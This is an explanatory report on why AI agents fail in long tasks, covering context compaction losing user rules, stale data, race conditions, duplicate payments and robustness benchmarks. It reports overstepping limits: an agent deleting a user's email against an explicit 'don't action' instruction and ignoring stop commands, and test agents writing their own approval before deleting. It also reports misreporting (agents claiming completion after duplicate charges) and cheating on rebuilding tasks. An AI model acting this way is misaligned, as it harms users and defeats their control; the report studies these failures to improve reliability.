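The best-known case of this kind involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to keep AI systems doing what people want. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a Mac mini at home. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to check another inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

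Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. The agent ran a command to trash every email in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on its list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It kept going, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut it down there. The extent of the damage is unclear. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

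According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If that inbox never produced enough text to need compacting, those weeks were little evidence of how the workflow would handle the real one.

She was less certain about the rest. Before the incident she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She wrote that she might have missed some and had not figured that part out. The screenshot shows commands and messages but not the summary, so readers cannot tell from it whether the instruction was missing. The archiving on her other accounts may also have contributed. If the summary described the whole job as clearing out old email, deleting messages from the new inbox would have looked like the obvious next step.

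Compaction is therefore the most likely explanation for the lost instruction, but outsiders cannot verify it from the posts. It does not explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue sent messages telling it to stop. The harness may have held those messages back until the agent finished what it was doing.

### Testing Yue's explanation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed their inbox experiment to test whether compaction could cause such an incident. The agent, running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had to suggest deletions and wait for permission. The researchers took 20 runs to the point of compaction and continued each five times, with a message such as "Keep going" that did not authorise deletion. In one of these sessions, the summary misstated the task as deleting promotional and spam email, and the agent deleted ten messages.

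No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, 30 of the 100 sessions included at least one deletion.

| After compaction | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Summary kept the instruction | 25 | 2 |
| Summary dropped the instruction | 75 | 28 |
| User repeated the instruction (separate test) | 100 | 13 |

Compaction can clearly cause this type of failure, but it does not always do so. The agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions in which it had lost the instruction, so an agent could lose a rule several times without any consequence the operator would see. The 30% figure is rough because the 100 sessions share 20 summaries, and the model is well behind the best ones of late 2026.

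More surprisingly, the last row shows that the agent deleted email in 13 sessions even though the instruction was in its context. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. A summary that presents deletion as the task probably competes with the repeated instruction. The length of the text can't explain the deletions, because it was much shorter than before compaction, when the agent always obeyed.

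*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) more directly separates the effect of losing a rule from the effect of long text. In each test, an agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then some harmless work, and finally a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke it with the full history in view, but after that history was compacted once, they broke it in 30% of episodes.

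One model, GLM-5.1, then received the same summary with and without the rule. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was restored. It also followed the rule when given a longer, uncompressed history.

Whether an agent breaks the rules appears to depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. On a subset of five tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. Each figure comes from only 15 episodes, so both are imprecise, but the difference is large.

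Chen found that compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points, compared with six points for general safety norms such as not revealing secrets, which models tend to follow without being told. An airline's rule about waiving change fees is vulnerable because the model has no other source for it.

These results overstate the risk for agents with longer summaries, because Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. When the limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%.

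### How often rules disappear

Estimates of how many rules survive compaction vary widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding sessions between people and an agent, and found that 81% of the users' 269 instructions survived the next compaction. The figure was about 75% when a second model judged the same summaries.

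Much of the difference probably comes from the setup. Most of the models that wrote summaries in the first study were small, and the researchers built many of the histories by joining separate conversations. In such a history, a rule about always using metric units has little to do with the surrounding text, so a summary is more likely to leave it out. The instructions in the second study came from people working on real tasks. But when Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked at rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%, so artificial rules cannot explain the whole gap.

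Compaction also loses some kinds of instructions more often than others. In the real sessions, it lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets which features the user wanted can often work them out from the files it has already written, but no file would show that the user had forbidden changes to the payment code.

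*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which a method that can't distinguish safety rules from other text shortens both at the same rate. This would still harm the rules more, because a description of a software feature can lose half its words and remain useful, while a rule as short as "ask before deleting" can't lose many without losing its meaning.

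Losses add up over a long run. In the program-rebuilding tasks of Salle and colleagues, the agents had three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this increase may come from a change in which models wrote the summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 left out 2.73 and 1.76 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run, so they may well have written most of the later summaries.

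The cheating in these runs started before the first compaction, so the lost rules do not explain it. Salle and colleagues raise the possibility that the cheating instead led to the loss of the rules, since an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to include it in its summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that rules survived compaction more often when users repeated them, gave them late in the conversation or labelled them as important. In one comparison, the label raised survival from 24% to 38%. Compacting earlier also helped. On one set of conversations, a rule in the first message survived 36% of the time in a 100,000-token history and 59% in a 50,000-token one. However, a harness that compacts earlier has to compact more often, and the researchers did not test which effect is larger over a whole session.

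### Vending-Bench and the full window

Agents that break down on long tasks don't necessarily do so because their context windows fill up. Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business from the previous section, is a good test of this because its individual decisions are simple but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. The Vending-Bench paper attributes derailed runs to misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders and repeated loops.

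However, the collapses did not coincide with the window filling up, so a full window did not trigger them. A larger window would not have helped an agent that misread a delivery schedule either, because it had the schedule and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Limited context may still have contributed to some of the collapses. Once the window is full, the harness has to keep removing text to make room, so an order could drop out long after the window first fills. To find out, someone would have to check whether each forgotten order was still in the window when the agent forgot it.

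Newer models may cope better. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. This is only a general description, and since the model's context window holds 1 million tokens, a task of that length must rely on something besides the window.

### Notes outside the window

A harness can store information in files or a database and retrieve it when the agent needs it. The stored text can be as long as necessary, and compaction does not alter it. But the model can use it only after the harness loads it back into the context window, so something has to decide what to save and when to fetch it.

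Saving the complete history avoids having to decide what to save. Salle and colleagues had the harness write this history to a file before each compaction and mention the file's location in the summary. On research papers, this made no clear difference to the two models with large context windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The method is also weak at recovering lost rules, because an agent whose context no longer includes the rule to ask before deleting has no reason to search the file for it.

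Retrieval, in which the harness or the agent searches stored text for relevant passages, has the same weakness when the agent writes the query. A search for "promotional emails" may not return a sentence about waiting for permission. Salle and colleagues cite an agent with compaction, built on GPT-5, that scored 70.5 on a test of finding particular facts but 0.1 on one where the answer depended on almost every line. Retrieval would presumably also do poorly on the second test, because a search returns only a few passages.

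Notes the agent writes for itself are shorter and easier to use, but they contain only what seemed important at the time, and they may be out of date when the agent reads them. After deleting Yue's email, OpenClaw told her that it had saved her instruction to memory as a hard rule. The rule would protect her inbox in future only if the harness put it back into the window before each deletion.

It is safer for the harness to restore rules automatically. Chen did this by keeping the rules separate from the history and adding them back after every compaction. In the main test this took about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations. Rules in the standing instructions also survived, because the harness never summarised them.

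This requires someone to identify the rules in advance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues automated that step with a small model that reads each user message, lists any lasting instructions and adds that list to every summary. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the rules, and the agents followed them 93% to 96% of the time in multiple-choice tests.

The method might still have missed Yue's instruction. The small model records an instruction only if it would clearly still apply after the user moved on to an unrelated question. It could easily have taken "Don't action until I tell you to" as part of the inbox task and left it out. The list also covers only what users write, so it would leave out a company rule that the agent had read in a document or an email.

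## Acting on out-of-date information

A fact in an agent's context window can be complete and correctly copied but still mislead the agent because the world has since changed. Information becomes outdated in four ways, which need different remedies.

| What has aged | Example at the airline | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from the model's training | The model learned last year's baggage rules | Looking up the rules |
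| A search index or cache (a stored copy that saves time) | The search tool returns yesterday's copy of the fares page | Querying the original source |
| A note from an earlier session | The agent's notes contain the customer's old address | Comparing the note with newer information |
| A fact the agent read earlier in the same run | One seat was left when the agent looked | Checking again at the moment of booking |

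### Dated answers about voting

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR on a study of seven chatbots before the November midterm elections. According to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained mistakes serious enough that someone relying on them might, for instance, miss a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

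These were chatbots answering questions, not agents carrying out tasks, and the 13.9% includes both outdated information and information that was never true. For example, Claude gave later registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district than the real ones, which could be either kind of error.

In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots about voting in ten US states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Of the answers in English, 6% were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate in other ways. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20% were outdated. The researchers had switched web search on, so web access does not guarantee a current answer. The chatbots may have found old pages, or relied on their training instead of what they found. The 6% outdated rate is probably higher than it would be nationwide, because the researchers chose the states partly for recent changes to their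 election rules.

### Old notes beside new ones

An agent that stores facts for months will eventually hold several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who changed teams. If the agent has one note placing him on each team, an ordinary similarity search matches both notes to the question "Which team is Sagan on now?" about equally well, because it ignores dates. In a test on 468 real facts that had changed, such a search ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time.

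Putting the newer of the top two results first meant that the current statement ranked first 92.5% of the time, up from 46%. But the old statement still appeared next to the new one, and one of the two language models answering from these results did worse than with the unsorted ones. Overwriting the old statement avoids this if the software recognises that both statements concern the same fact. A method that matched full names ranked the current statement first 97% of the time, but only 17% when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

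A note can also become outdated even when no newer version exists. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message does not mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should take the injury into account. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios with three questions each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models they tested, answered 55.2% correctly.

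When a newer message implied that a fact had changed, such as a home city, Gemini identified the old fact as outdated 92% of the time when asked directly, but objected only 30% of the time when the question assumed the old fact was still true. Customers' requests often contain such assumptions. For example, "Send the ticket to my work address" assumes that the address in the agent's notes is current.

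An agent can find the latest information and still fail to act on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 episodes in which the search had returned the latest value, and the agent acted on it in only 30. Chao and colleagues had more success with a prototype that decides which older notes to retire whenever new information arrives. On a test they also designed, it raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, from 8.7% to 68.0%.

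### One seat left

At 10:00 the booking agent looks up Friday's flights and finds one seat left on the morning flight. It offers the seat to the customer, who goes to check a calendar. At 10:02 another passenger buys the seat on the airline's website. At 10:03 the customer accepts. The agent's working text still contains "1 seat left", so it calls the booking tool.

If the tool writes the booking to the database without checking that the seat is still free, the airline has sold the seat twice. If the tool rejects the booking, the agent can apologise and look for another flight.

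Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and it is much older than language models. Agents lengthen the time between the check and the action because the model has to generate text in between. *S-Bus* (2026) estimates the age of a fact by multiplying the number of steps since the agent read it by the average time per step. With 15-second steps, a fact read seven steps ago is 105 seconds old.

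In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps in 66 tasks involving banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. In 56 of them, an early tool call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. These were potential errors rather than actual ones. Rewording the user's request to discourage such plans only reduced the number with a gap from 55 to 53. Merging the two tool calls into one was more effective, cutting the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

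### Whether agents notice time passing

An agent might avoid some of these errors by checking again after a long pause. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from stock markets to archives, and gave each a short, medium or long pause before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from the information it already had.

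The study measured how often 18 models agreed with people about whether a tool call was needed. Random guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, because the models had no way to know how much time had passed. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, including when people thought it unnecessary.

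A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, and extra training on such conversations greatly improved several small models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But even an agent that always tracked elapsed time correctly could lose the seat if someone else bought it in the second between rechecking and booking.

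### Remedies from databases

Databases prevent this error in three main ways. The simplest is to make the check part of the write. The tool sends a single instruction, "book this seat if it is still free", and the database allows no other change between the check and the write. Another is to give each record a version number that goes up with every change. The tool notes the number when it reads the record, and the database accepts the write only if the number hasn't changed. The third is a lock, which stops anyone else from changing the record until the lock's holder has finished.

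Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested these methods on 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. They scripted a competing change to occur at the worst possible moment. Checking in a separate step before writing led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as not checking, because the competing change always came after the check. All three database methods reduced the rate to zero.

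Version numbers also blocked 80% of the writes that would have been safe despite a change elsewhere. For example, a booking could fail because someone had updated the flight's departure gate. Checking the relevant conditions during the write blocked none of these safe writes, but it protects only against problems that someone thought to list. All five hazards that the conditions did not cover got through.

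The tools have to enforce these checks because a model may carry them out incorrectly. When the researchers let small open models supply the version number, 4.9% of decisions resulted in unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the changed record. When the software kept the number itself, there were no unsafe writes. Larger models would probably copy the number more reliably, but there is no reason to depend on that when the software can keep it.

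Locks cause problems when agents are slow. If the booking agent locked the flight's record while the customer checked a calendar, nobody else could book the flight in the meantime. A temporary hold on one seat would do less harm. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks where wasting a model call is worse than missing a chance to work on the same item, because an agent that cannot get the lock stops before making the call.

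Another approach is to keep the agent's working text current. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) proposes that the harness record the source of each tool result and update the result when the source changes. This works only for changes the harness can observe, and the booking tool would still need its own check.

### Paying twice

An agent can also be wrong about the effects of its own actions. Suppose it charges a customer a change fee and the payment service takes the money, but the reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout, as it would if the request had never arrived. Trying again may charge the customer twice, but giving up may leave the fee unpaid.

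The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key only once and answers any repeat with the original result. An ordinary program resends the same request with the same key, but a language model writes the request again from scratch. Wang and colleagues point out that a key derived from the original request may then not match.

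*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), for example, computes its key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the time period. If the description changes from "Change fee, Friday flight" to "Fee for flight change", the key changes too, and the service treats the retry as a new payment. The same happens if an identical retry falls in the next time period. Restarting the agent from a saved point does not undo the payment, and the restored agent may make it again.

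*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat actions by mistake. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked with simulated services for billing, email, posts and other jobs, and were instructed to perform every action exactly once. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
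|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out, but returned an error | 8% |
| It was still on its way when the agent saw a timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Strong models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. This works if only the reply was lost, but if the request is still on its way, the check finds nothing and the agent sends a second request.

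Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. Until a late request takes effect, the agent sees the same thing as if the request had never arrived. An agent that eventually retries missing requests will therefore also retry any request that is late enough. Waiting longer helps, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

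Agents made fewer duplicates when they had no way to check (13%) than when they did (28% to 31%). They usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check, but when they could, they trusted a result that might be out of date.

When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Of the retries of late requests, 432 reused the original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. In another 56, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. The agent changed the key in only two retries, for instance by adding "-retry1", and both produced duplicates.

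The mismatch that Wang and colleagues describe therefore seems rare when a tool has a separate field for the key, though keys computed from the wording can still cause it. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and keep it regardless of what the model writes. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so without such protection the airline might first hear of a double charge from the customer.

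### Changes the user cannot see

The agent itself can also change between runs. Its supplier may alter the model, its settings, the harness or the servers, and the tools it calls may change too. If a payment service renames a field, the agent will usually get an error message it can read and respond to, but there may be no error if the service starts to expect the fee in pence instead of pounds.

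Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how its coding agent, Claude Code, got worse for some users in spring 2026. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the working text. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn.

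A developer whose agent had worked well for weeks might have left a session open over a long lunch. Afterwards, the agent would have kept editing files but repeatedly lost its reasons for earlier edits. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. A colleague who took no break would have had no trouble, and neither would the developer in a new session. The failure would have seemed random to both of them, but it came from a specific bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April.

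Two other changes made the pattern harder to see. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it restored the earlier setting on 7 April. On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, 100 words in final replies. It withdrew this instruction four days later, after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

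Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. The models did stay the same, but Anthropic reduced their reasoning to make them faster, although its own tests had shown that this slightly lowered their intelligence. It told users about that change within the product. But it did not know about the deletion bug, which got past code reviews and automated tests. An unrelated display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and finding the cause took more than a week.

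An earlier server fault affected some users much more than others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that in August 2025 a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Users who had reached a wrong server were likely to reach it again, so some had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its evaluations did not detect the problem.

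### Telling a change from bad luck

A user who sees several failures after a long run of successes cannot tell from the failures alone whether something has changed. The requests may have been harder, or the agent may have failed by chance. Repeating a fixed set of tasks on a schedule rules out harder requests as the cause and shows how much results vary by chance.

Suppose the airline runs each of 50 booking tasks four times a week, and the agent normally succeeds in 90% of the 200 runs. If runs are independent, the weekly total will vary around 180 with a standard deviation of about √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.2. A total of 176 would be unremarkable, but 160 or fewer would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 weeks, so the airline should look for a change.

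Smaller tests are much less informative. With only 20 runs a day, the agent would succeed 16 times or fewer about one day in eight, even if nothing had changed. A drop of three percentage points is hard to detect even with 200 runs, because it means only six fewer successes, which is well within normal variation. The airline would need roughly 800 runs to detect it reliably.

The tasks also have to reproduce the conditions in which the agent works. A test that always starts a new session would have missed Claude Code's deletion bug. So would a test that called the model directly, because the bug was in the harness. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would hardly change the average, and if routing is sticky, a test from one account might never encounter it. Anthropic said after the 2025 faults that it would continuously run quality tests on the systems its customers use, and after the 2026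 faults that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code.

The airline should run the tasks on a saved copy of its flight database, because the correct answers would go out of date with live data. If the score falls, the airline can repeat the tasks with the previous version of its harness and instructions. If the score then recovers, the cause is probably something the airline changed. If it does not, the airline should suspect the model, the supplier's servers or the tools.

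## Reworded requests, ambiguous tasks and faulty tools

An agent may also fail because something around the task has changed, such as the customer's wording or the layout of a tool's reply. To test for this, researchers run a set of tasks, change something that should not affect the right answer, and run the tasks again. The robustness score is the ratio of the two success rates, capped at 1:

R = min(success rate after the change / original success rate, 1)

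If the booking agent handles 80% of requests correctly in their original wording and 72% after rewording, it scores 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. If it handled 84% after rewording, the ratio would be 1.05, which the formula caps at 1.

The cap biases the score slightly downward. Chance will sometimes raise the second success rate and sometimes lower it, but the formula counts only the drops, so an agent unaffected by wording will score slightly below 1 on average. The ratio also compares total successes rather than results on each task, so an agent that failed ten tasks it had solved before rewording and solved ten it had failed would get a perfect score.

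### What the Princeton study changed

Rabanser and colleagues tested three kinds of change. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. They changed the format of the tools' data without changing its meaning, so that 14:00 became 2:00 PM and "flight_number" became "flightNumber". They also ran a program that had a 20% chance of interfering with each tool call, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors and refusals to accept more requests.

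On Princeton's tracker, which averages over both benchmarks, the 15 agents had median scores of 1.00 for faults, 0.96 for formats and 0.87 for rewording. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most models have reached the ceiling on faults and formats, while sensitivity to rewording still varies substantially. In these averages, though, the gap between the worst and best agents is about the same for all three: 0.81 to 1.00 for faults, 0.82 to 1.00 for formats and 0.76 to 0.96 for rewording. Rewording differs more clearly in that it made every agent succeed less often.

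Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give scores for individual models on the airline tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Robustness on GAIA* give two weaker results from an earlier version of the study.

| Model | Tasks | Original success | Faults | Formats | Rewording |
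|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Airline | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Airline | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Airline | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (earlier version) | Airline | 42.3% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| o1 (earlier version) | GAIA | 34.7% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score for rewording means only that its failure rate stays at about four in five however the customer words the request. Small differences in scores on the airline tasks also mean little. GPT-5.5's score of 0.92 for formats, for example, corresponds to losing fewer than two tasks out of 26.

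Rewording lowered success rates more on GAIA, the set of research questions, than on the airline tasks. GPT-5.5 lost nothing on the airline tasks, but its average on the tracker implies a score of about 0.90 on GAIA. For o1, a score of 0.60 means that success fell from 34.7% to about 21%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools allow only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited harm, while on the open web it can lead the agent to a different search.

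The near-perfect fault scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test program repaired most of its own faults. After triggering one, it retried the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. In a run with ten calls, the agent had roughly a one in five chance of encountering any fault. Nine in ten of these faults were obvious, such as a timeout or an error message, and none was a plausible but wrong value.

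A wrong value is harder to handle because the agent gets no signal to try again. In an article about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes a tool that reports success and returns well-structured data in which every value is wrong. He writes that in three benchmarks from mid-2026, ToolMaze, ToolBench-X and ToolFailBench, agents were far worse at recovering from tool failures than at completing tasks with working tools, and that larger models did not eliminate the difference. This is a secondhand summary, but it is consistent with the gap in the Princeton test. A fault score of 1.00 is not evidence that an airline's agent would notice a fare tool returning last year's prices.

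### Three bags or three checked bags

A rewording test is fair only if the new wording asks for the same thing. A reader of the researchers' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, pointed out a paraphrase in the paper that changes the request. The original customer has "3 checked bags", while the paraphrase says "a few bags", three in total. Someone with three bags might check two and carry the third on board, which would change the fee. An agent that charged for two bags would then fail the test because the paraphrase was ambiguous.

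The objection is correct about the example, but it does not directly undermine the results, because the paper uses the example to illustrate a different style of rewording from the one behind the reported scores. The style behind the scores has its own problems. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase names France and Paris, which answers part of the question for the agent. The automatic filter removed formatting debris and texts under ten characters, so it would not catch a change in meaning. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore come from GPT-4o's paraphrasing, and errors like the one about Paris could hide some real sensitivity.

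Flawed tasks also seem to lower the score. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.89 for rewording on the 26 sound airline tasks in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, but 0.84 on all 50 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. The gap is small but consistent with ambiguous tasks being more sensitive to wording.

### Rewording and faults together

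In practice, an agent may face an oddly worded request and a broken tool at the same time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varied repetition, wording and faults in one experiment. Its 20 simulated tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and each ran twice in every combination of three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. A program checked the final state, for instance whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat. Two models, two kinds of harness and some extra tests of single faults brought the total to 1,280 runs.

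Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 96.9% of runs with the original wording. At the highest level of rewording, which added irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, it succeeded on 88.1%, a ratio of 0.91. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%, a ratio of 0.93. These ratios are close to the Princeton median of 0.87, so in both studies rewording reduced a typical agent's successes by roughly a tenth.

Their results agree less on faults. Gupta reports that faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points with a simple harness and by 10 with one that had the agent reflect on its failures, and that rewording and faults together brought Gemini down to 84.0%. One likely reason is that faults affected about 17.5% of tool calls and no program retried the failed calls for the agents, so they met far more faults than in the Princeton test. But when Gupta tested faults separately, agents that faced the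 same mixture of faults still succeeded in 77 of 80 runs, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The more detailed conclusions are based on very few runs. Gupta identifies refusals to accept more requests as the most harmful fault, but this fault meant 75 successes in 80 runs instead of 77. Both models are also old, and two runs per setting provide little evidence about consistency.

### Three suspected causes on the desktop

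Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, asked why an agent that can do a task once doesn't always do it again. They used OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop programs that they operate by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers suspected that the inconsistency came from chance during the run, ambiguous instructions, and plans that differed between runs. They changed each of these in turn and ran every task three times.

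To see which tasks had changed, they used two paired tests. McNemar's test looks only at whether the agent solved a task in all three runs. If *b* tasks became consistently solved after the change and *c* tasks stopped being so, the statistic is:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the change made no real difference, about as many tasks should be gained as lost, and the test statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. With 30 tasks gained and 10 lost, for example, the statistic would be 20² / 40 = 10. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task, so it also counts an improvement from one success in three attempts to two.

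One test tried to remove chance from three small open models by running them at temperature zero on a server whose arithmetic did not depend on batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three models still solved some tasks in some runs but not others, presumably because the desktop itself did not behave identically each time. Giving the models a fixed plan as well offset Qwen's loss but brought no consistent further gain.

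The table shows how often three stronger models solved a task in all three runs under the other changes. The last two rows build on the clarified instructions.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, without specific feedback | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
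| Up to five retries, with an explanation of what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with that plan refined once more | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

To test the effect of ambiguity, the researchers rewrote each instruction to state what the grading program would check. The improvement was statistically significant for GPT-5 and Claude on McNemar's test, but for Kimi only on the more sensitive Wilcoxon test. GPT-5 and Claude did about as well with one attempt at a clear instruction as with up to five retries of an unclear one. This was not true of Kimi, which gained much more from retries.

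The best results came from a simulated user, a language model that looked at a failed attempt and explained how it differed from what the user wanted. Some ambiguities show up only once the work has begun, so an instruction written beforehand may not address them.

Clearer requests would probably help less than this in ordinary use, because both the rewritten instructions and the simulated user drew on the grading program. A real customer may not know which details the agent will get wrong.

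Clarification also raised average success nearly as much as it raised success on all three runs. GPT-5's average rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, so the gap between the two measures narrowed only from 12.2 points to 10.5. The gap narrowed from 9.0 points to 5.8 for Claude and widened slightly for Kimi. Much of the variation between runs therefore remained after the instructions were clear. Some of the ambiguous tasks must have made the agent fail consistently because it chose the same wrong interpretation every time.

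**Plans.** Steadier plans can help, but only if they are good. A plan drawn from earlier successes and failures helped GPT-5, and refining it helped further. Kimi also improved, but Claude did significantly worse with the first version of its plan. The researchers suspect that Claude often worked by writing code, and that the program reviewing its earlier runs could not see the code's effects on the screen.

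### When the request leaves a gap

Suppose a customer asks to move to "a Friday morning flight" and there are two reasonable options, a cheap one at 7:10 and a direct one at 9:30. If the agent picks the cheap one on some runs and the direct one on others, a grader that accepts only the direct flight will record intermittent failure, even though every run did what the customer literally asked.

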